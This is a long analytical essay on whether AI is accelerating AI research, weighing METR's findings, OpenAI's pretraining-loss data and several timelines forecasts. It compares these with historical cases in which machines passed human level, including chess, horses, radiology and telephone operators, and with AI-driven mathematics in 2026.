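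A one-time jump in capability would have a different cause from a change of slope. Soon after Mythos Preview appeared, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times as large. A company can't increase model size that much every few months. Todd thought the increase in size, or chance, explained the model's result better than faster research did.

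Later models have made it hard to defend the idea that progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone would still fit a single jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased models do not. METR's statement about training computation also counts against a jump, though dprkay points out that it may mean only that computation hasn't been doubling faster than before, which would still allow for one unusually large model.

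The choice between METR's line and a jump with a new slope makes little difference to a forecast one year ahead. On METR's line, scores rise by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. With a jump and a new slope, they would rise at 1.63 times the earlier rate, or about 25 points a year. Only a jump with no change of slope would make a large difference, because the rate would return to about 15.

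The cause of the steeper slope is harder to settle. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) observes that progress in OpenAI's models had already doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's models had a speed-up of about the same size only in late 2025. If AI's help with research had added to the gains from reasoning, progress at the leading edge of the whole industry should have sped up twice, and it has not. Anthropic may just have gone through the same change a year later.

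This fits METR's finding that the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when its analysis includes models from every developer. METR suggests that the gap may arise because Anthropic's earlier progress looks slower than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Either way, a claim about AI overtaking people depends on the best models from any developer, so the lower ratio is at least as relevant as the higher one. The delayed-reasoning explanation also fits METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's account of 2026, which relied mostly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

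### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On November 22, OpenAI released data that reasoning training can't explain. Companies first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then teach it to follow instructions and reason. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in text it hadn't seen, so a lower loss means better predictions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that this simple measure tracks the main source of progress in AI, and that companies should use it as a shared standard when they agree on safety measures.

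overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. One would ordinarily expect the decline to slow, because each tenfold increase in training computation usually lowers the loss by less than the one before.

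OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to the middle of that range would take more than three years at the old rate and five to six months at the new one. But no one has observed what a model can do at a loss it has never reached. Yudkowsky responded to the figures by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

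The factor of seven also exaggerates how much faster ability is growing. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they came out almost three years apart. During those years, time horizons grew from minutes to hours, mostly because of reasoning and other training after pretraining. The old slope was low partly because OpenAI was making its progress elsewhere, so any return to improving pretraining would have looked dramatic by comparison.

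The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed the way its models split text into tokens after GPT-4, which can shift the scores, and it admits that the test sample is small. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The sample may also contain code written by recent models, since AI now writes much of OpenAI's code, and closely related models would predict that code unusually well.

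The loss data remain useful because they come from a different company and don't depend on benchmarks. Anthropic's late adoption of reasoning training can't explain better pretraining at OpenAI. But the data don't show why OpenAI's pretraining improved. Its researchers may have found better methods with AI's help, found them without it, or trained much larger models.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

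If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because models' ability also depends on computing power, which AI did not increase. Cotra (2026) worked out how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in its study or see the redacted evidence.

Her starting point is that ability tracks effective compute, so the growth rates of training computation and software efficiency add. If training computation keeps growing at the old rate $g_C$, and software efficiency used to grow at $g_S$, then doubling the total requires software to grow $x$ times as fast, where

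$$g_C + x\,g_S = 2\,(g_C + g_S), \qquad x = 2 + \frac{g_C}{g_S}$$

If software and computation used to contribute equally, $x$ is 3. If software contributed twice as much as computation, $x$ is 2.5. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, then widens the range to 2–3 because the doubling is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

She then assumes that labor and computing power for experiments count equally in software research ($a$ = 0.5 in the feedback model). Without faster growth in computing power, labor has to multiply by the square of the speed-up, which is between 4 and 9.

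Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues observed. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep the pace at twice the old rate. She estimates that the required uplift would be about 10 after several months.

She means that researchers get as much done as if they lived ten days for every day that passed in the rest of the world. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the same quantity as the number at which a company would be equally happy with its AI or with employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, that many times faster. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, because they would have to coordinate and many would wait for each other's results.

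The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows the results of her first two steps for different speed-ups and different weights for labor, assuming that training computation and software previously contributed equally.

| Overall speed-up from AI | Labor weight 0.4 | Labor weight 0.5 | Labor weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 1.7 | 8.9 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 4.8 |
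| 3 | 56 | 25 | 10 |

Kwa's July note reaches a lower figure. He treats progress as a single process with labor and computing power as inputs, and gives labor a weight of 0.55, following an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Doubling progress then takes 3.5 times as much labor. He leaves out the separate step for training computation and the allowance for ideas getting harder to find, and these omissions account for most of his disagreement with Cotra.

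Her figure does agree with that of Anthropic's staff, who estimated in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But they answered informal polls by reacting to messages with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In an earlier METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about that much.

The staff estimates have also been well above outsiders' figures. For Mythos Preview, the staff average was 4, while Todd reported that Greenblatt put the true value at about 1.6, enough to speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Kwa's calculation from the amount of code gave a central estimate of about 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026. If all the outside estimates are right, the labor uplift rose from 1.6 in the spring to about 10 in November. That would be a very large change in half a year,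 so it seems more likely that the spring estimates were too low or the November one is too high.

### A year to superintelligence

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Two published figures can illustrate how the time could be so short. Lifland and colleagues consider a case in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. At those rates, what used to be a year's progress takes 10 months in May and about 7 in November. If each unit of progress raises the pace by the same percentage, that time keeps falling at a constant rate. It falls by almost 3 months in half a year, so it would reach zero about 14 months after November, around January 2028.

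The time can't reach zero, so the line must stop being accurate before then. The date is also sensitive to the measurements. If the figure for May had been 1.4, the same calculation would give March 2029. Most importantly, the method assumes that $a\lambda$ exceeds $b$. Two measurements six months apart can't show that it does, because a one-time speed-up spread over those months would produce the same measurements.

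### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

In November, Lifland and colleagues tried several methods to estimate when there will be what they call a superhuman AI researcher. Roughly, this means a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Most of the methods extend a trend, and one uses a toy model by Tom Davidson of the think tank Forethought.

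| Method | Main assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the trend in AI's research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | Progress stays at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far it has automated research tasks | Automation keeps spreading as it has so far | Late 2027 |
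| Extend the extra uplift from each point on the capability index | Each point keeps adding more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Project's own model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | AI keeps adding to the speed of research | February 2027 |

All the forecasters concluded that such a researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the forecaster with the shortest timelines, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

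Several of these dates don't depend on an intelligence explosion. The first method assumes a steady pace of progress and still gives 2027, because AI is already improving quickly and the forecasters think it has little further to go. Doubting an intelligence explosion therefore isn't enough reason to dismiss the forecast.

The methods give similar results partly because they rely on much of the same evidence. Most of them use METR's report or Anthropic's own figures, and Lifland and colleagues call the METR report the largest influence on their change of mind. If that report overstates the speed-up, most of the dates would move later.

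The February date deserves the least weight. Before the report, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. Keeping only the few simulated histories with a speed-up that large makes sense if the speed-up is certain. But METR's range starts at 1.3, and a speed-up that small was hardly unlikely under the model. Lifland and colleagues found that the date moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, and they are still working out why their model was wrong.

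### Shorter timelines and an intelligence explosion

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people have drawn from METR's findings. He considers the evidence strong that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

To judge how likely an explosion is, he asks what the recent speed-up implies about each stage of the loop when computing power is held fixed. The stages correspond to the three exponents in the feedback model.

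Davidson raised his estimate most for $\lambda$, which measures how much research labor a gain in ability provides. A moderate rise on the capability index seems to have brought a large increase in useful labor. He changed his mind less about whether labor can raise total research effort without more computing power. Some economists had predicted that faster work would achieve little while computing power grew at its old rate, and a roughly twofold speed-up is strong evidence against that prediction. If software progress has become two to three times as fast, the share of research that can't be sped up is at most a third to a half. Computing power could still become the bottleneck after another doubling or two, which Davidson always thought was the most plausible version of the objection. Some software improvements may also work only in larger models, so companies couldn't find them without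 larger training runs.

He learned little about how quickly ideas get harder to find. Part of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. It offered easy gains for a while, which suggests research effort achieved more than he had expected, but the next method may not offer gains as easily. He argues that people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up should change their minds more about how quickly ideas get harder to find, since something else must have made progress easier.

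Davidson concludes that the loop may or may not lead to an explosion, and he is less confident that it will than Lifland and colleagues are. His caution seems right, because companies have kept adding computing power and staff, so nobody has observed the loop running on software alone. We should learn more in the next year. If Anthropic's researchers become several times as productive again but progress stays at about twice the old rate, ideas are getting harder to find about as fast as AI adds labor. If progress climbs to three or four times the old rate while computing power grows no faster than before, the loop is probably strong enough to cause an explosion.

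Even if it isn't, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. Ten years of progress at the old pace would then take between three and five years.

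## What happened where machines passed the human level

In some fields, machines passed the best people years ago. These fields provide a test of the last two premises of the argument from curves: that a known level of the measured quantity corresponds to human ability, and that reaching that level leads to displacement.

### How wide the human range is

AI Impacts, a project that researches the history of AI progress, measured how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human. Chess took about 49 years (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). Draughts, or checkers, took about 38 (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020), and Go took more than 30 (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). Sorting photographs into categories took only three (AI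 Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

| Field | Machine reaches beginner level | Machine reaches the level of the best person | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| Sorting photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew with pancreatic cancer, and Chinook became champion without having beaten him. In chess, Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the date most people would name, but winning one short match doesn't prove that a machine is the stronger player. AI Impacts uses 2006 instead, when a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2,902 and the highest human rating on record was Kasparov's 2,851.

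The larger difficulty in dating when machines reached the human level is that people's abilities differ so much. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner, through 1,500 for an average player and 2,200 for a professional, to 2,882, the record Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. If machines' ratings rose in a straight line from 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, they passed the average player around 1973 and the professional around 1990. People who agree on these facts may still date the human level at chess to 1973 or 2006, depending on whether they compare computers with average players or the best ones.

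So premise 4 holds for chess only if we specify which humans the programs are compared with. When a score doubles every year, as in the translation example, that choice changes the date when machines pass the human level by only a few years, but chess programs took half a century to cross the range of human ability.

The range for photographs was narrow partly because nobody sorts them as a career. The test allows five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a picture belongs to. AI Impacts recruited five untrained people, some of them its own staff, who got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The better of two researchers who had practiced on a few hundred pictures got 94.9%, the best score by a trained person. One program reached 84.7% in 2012 and another reached 95.5% in 2015. If thousands of people had trained for this from childhood, as they do for chess, the top of the range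 would be higher and machines would have passed it later. Many human baselines in AI research, including METR's, also come from only a few people per task. A model reported to have passed "the human level" on a new benchmark has therefore often passed a point somewhere in the middle of what people could do with practice.

### Steady ratings and a quick reversal

Chess has the best record of what happens during and after the crossing, because the Elo rating system puts people and programs on one scale. The difference between two ratings predicts the result. If $D$ is the machine's rating minus the person's, the machine's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

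$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

When the machine is 400 points behind, $10^{-D/400}$ is 10, and the machine's expected score is 1/11, or about 9%. Its expected score is 50% at equal ratings and 10/11, or about 91%, when it is 400 points ahead. The next table applies the formula to a person with Carlsen's record rating of 2,882.

| Year | Best program's rating | Its expected score against 2,882 |
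|---|---|---|
| 1957 | About 800 | Practically 0% |
| 2006 | 2,902 | 53% |
| 2008 | 3,238 | 89% |
| 2019 | 3,529 | 98% |
| 2020 | 3,558 | 98% |

Chess programs' ratings rose steadily, by an average of 43 points a year up to 2006 and 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found only one notable jump between 1984 and 2018, which came in 2008 and equaled about four years of ordinary progress. Part of that jump came from hardware, because the Swedish association that rates the programs had just moved some of them to faster computers.

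At about 45 points a year, a machine takes roughly 18 years to go from 400 points behind a given player to 400 points ahead. For decades before that, the player wins nearly every game and could easily conclude that the machines are not improving. Afterward, the player almost never wins. Someone who watched only the results would have seen little change between 1957 and 1990, and then a reversal within one career.

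The programs also didn't slow down at the human level, which is what Chalmers's point about evolution would lead one to expect. Nothing about 2,882 is special to a computer. (The highest ratings are less certain than they look, because programs earn them mostly by playing each other. The Swedish association last tied its scale to games against people in 2000. The series in Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) adds another source of error, since its compilers copied the figures up to 2019 by hand from a video.)

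### After the crossing

For some years after 1997, a person and a program together could beat a program alone. Kasparov promoted such matches from 1998. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an open online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Their skill lay mostly in knowing which program to trust in which position. As the programs improved, overruling them made things worse more often, and by the mid-2010s a human partner added little or nothing at normal playing speeds. Nobody can date the end of this period precisely, because organizers had largely stopped holding the tournaments. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to think, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

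In chess, human supervision of the machine was useful for perhaps 10 to 15 years before it stopped helping. This is evidence against the expectation that people will keep their jobs by supervising AI. But hospital administrators and site foremen have a good deal of local knowledge to contribute, which chess supervisors did not.

People also got better at chess. Bilalić (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, found that the best players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when personal computers and the internet arrived, and again in the late 2010s, with engines based on neural networks. Carlsen has called one of these engines, AlphaZero, his hero. The top human level rose, but far too slowly to catch the machines.

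Chess is thriving. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, and the 2024 world championship had a prize fund of $2.5 million. In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford points out that the app on his phone can play at grandmaster level, and he offers the game's continued popularity as a message of hope. It is hopeful for chess players, whose audience pays to watch two people compete under rules that ban engines. If spectators had only wanted the strongest possible moves, the profession would have ended about 20 years ago. Few jobs have customers who value the human effort in this way, and someone who needs a tax return filed doesn't care whether the accountant found it difficult.

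### Jones's horses

Andy Jones, one of the first researchers Anthropic hired, drew a much darker lesson from the same ratings in a short 2025 essay called *Horses*. He gives two examples in which machines improved steadily but suddenly matched the horses or human players they competed with. Steam engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, he writes, and for the first 120 years this had no noticeable effect on horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, the number of horses in the United States fell by 90%. Chess programs gained 50 rating points a year for 40 years. A grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% of them ten years later.

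Jones then turns to his own job, where in 2024 he and other long-serving staff were answering about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. That December, Anthropic's model, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80% of the questions Jones used to get had gone to Claude, which was answering 30,000 a month at about a thousandth of the cost. He hopes people will get the two decades that horses had, but expects much less.

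Both historical changes were slower than he suggests. Ten years at 50 points a year is 500 points, which takes a machine's expected score from 19% to 81%. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 760 points, or 15 years. The US Department of Agriculture counted roughly 25 million horses and mules on farms in 1920, 19 million in 1930, 8 million in 1950 and 3 million in 1960. The number fell by about 60% between 1930 and 1950, not 90%, and most of the decline was spread over 40 years.

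Replacing horses took that long because farmers were ready to switch at different times, though each might do so in a single season. A farmer compared the cost of a tractor with the cost of a team, and the result depended on the size of the farm, the price of feed and whether the bank would lend. The tractor also had to be able to do nearly everything. Early models could plow but couldn't cultivate between rows of growing corn, so many farmers who owned one kept horses as well. In 1924, International Harvester began selling the Farmall, which could do both.

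Jones rightly points out that better engines increased demand for horses for most of the 19th century, which people who cite past adjustments tend to leave out. Railroads needed horses to haul goods to and from the stations, and the number of horses in the United States grew sixfold from about 4 million in 1840. A hundred years of rising demand did not protect horses once a machine could do the remaining work. Comparative advantage did not protect them either, because the work still left to them no longer paid for their feed.

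The analogy with horses is much weaker on what happens next. The number of horses fell because their owners stopped breeding them. People, unlike horses, can move to other work, own the machines and pass laws about them, so losing a market for their labor need not mean losing control, let alone dying out. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people may have less say over those laws once nobody needs their work. Jones's case is closer to what usually happens at first. A machine took over most of the work of answering questions, the number of questions people asked grew more than sevenfold, and Jones kept his job because answering questions was only part of it.

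### Radiologists, translators and telephone operators

Radiology is the standard example of a profession that survived predictions of its end. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. A year later, researchers at Stanford University published a model that beat radiologists at spotting pneumonia on a test set of chest X-rays. But Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American radiology programs offered a record 1,208 training positions in 2025. Vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015.

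Mousa gives several reasons. The models do worse in hospitals than on tests, most detect only a few conditions each, and regulators and insurers are reluctant to let the models work alone. One study also found that radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on tasks like talking to patients and other doctors, and supervising scans.

If AI took over all of that 36%, a radiologist could handle 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times as many patients. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than 56%, and doctors tend to order more scans when they are cheaper and faster. If a machine took over 95% of a job, the remaining worker could do 20 times as much, and demand seldom grows twentyfold. Radiology is therefore good evidence that outperforming experts on a test doesn't by itself displace them, but it isn't evidence about an AI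 that could also do the other 64% of the work.

The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimated in 2025 that, without machine translation, the United States would have added over 28,000 more translating jobs between 2010 and 2023. The occupation still grew, so the total number of jobs alone doesn't show the effect.

In the early 20th century, connecting telephone calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women. The first automatic exchange opened in 1892, but AT&T began to adopt the technology widely only around 1920, and by 1940 it had converted more than half of the national network. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied cities as they switched over and found that automation eliminated most of the operators' jobs. Ten years later, women who had held those jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work. But the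 next generation of young women found jobs at about the same rate as before, many of them as secretaries or in restaurants.

Connecting calls was almost all of an operator's job, callers didn't mind who did it, and the machine eventually did it more cheaply. When all three conditions hold, machines that pass the human level do displace workers, even if it takes decades. Radiologists don't fully meet any of the conditions, and chess players don't meet the second at all. In every case so far, though, people who lost their work could move to jobs that machines couldn't yet do. If the generality claim is right, that option will disappear, and past occupations can't show what would happen then.

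### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians are now seeing this happen in their own field. In mid-2025, AI matched the best high school students at the Mathematical Olympiad. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. That advance took about 16 months, whereas chess programs took about 16 years to get from a professional's level to the champion's.

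djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* supplies a baseline from before AI. Among notable conjectures listed on Wikipedia, the time to a proof had a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about 21 problems out of 100 in 34 years, and about a third of one problem in six months. The recent pace is some 90 times faster. (The two lists of problems differ, so the ratio is rough.)

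On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 of the approximately 4,000 open problems it had posed to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Only 21% are counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

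The model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted, and no person had solved any of them. This is another case where the human level depends on the comparison. The model is far from able to solve every problem it is given, but it is well ahead of mathematicians at finding proofs.

Whether this displaces mathematicians depends on what their work is for. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao (2026) published a declaration signed by him and 24 other Fields Medalists. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to mark progress toward that goal, because the solver had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying the idea until a student could learn it from a textbook. The signatories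 fear that a flood of answers will cut this process short. They also worry about students, who learn to do research by working on problems of suitable difficulty.

The medalists are disputing premise 1 of the argument from curves. The number of solved problems tracked understanding well while people solved them, but it may now stop doing so. By mid-September more than 7,000 people had signed.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who thinks the objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says what counts as understanding has changed before. The human proof that classifies the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. A whole community may be needed to interpret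 what an AI produces, and he doesn't think that is necessarily a defect.

That would leave mathematicians with plenty to do as interpreters. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that if people understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they would find uses for them, some practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the center of mathematics. He also mentions the obvious alternative of leaving the understanding and the applications to AI as well.

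Mathematicians can't simply copy the chess players' solution. djbinder points out that professional Go players can keep competing with each other however strong the programs become, but mathematics is cumulative, and a theorem stays proved. Someone could still rediscover a proof for pleasure, as people climb mountains that have a cable car, but universities and research councils are unlikely to pay thousands of salaries for that. They might pay for people who understand mathematics well enough to teach it, judge which questions matter and explain the answers to engineers, as long as people do those things better than machines or students prefer to learn from people.

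Six months is too short for any of this to show up in hiring. For now, mathematics looks more like chess in the years when teams of people and machines did best. People choose the problems, and machines do much of the work. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, doesn't expect this to last. In his prize lecture he suggested that within a few years AI will also be better than people at proposing conjectures and finding the right definitions. He has kept his chair in Toronto but is stepping away from mathematics for a time to work at Google DeepMind.
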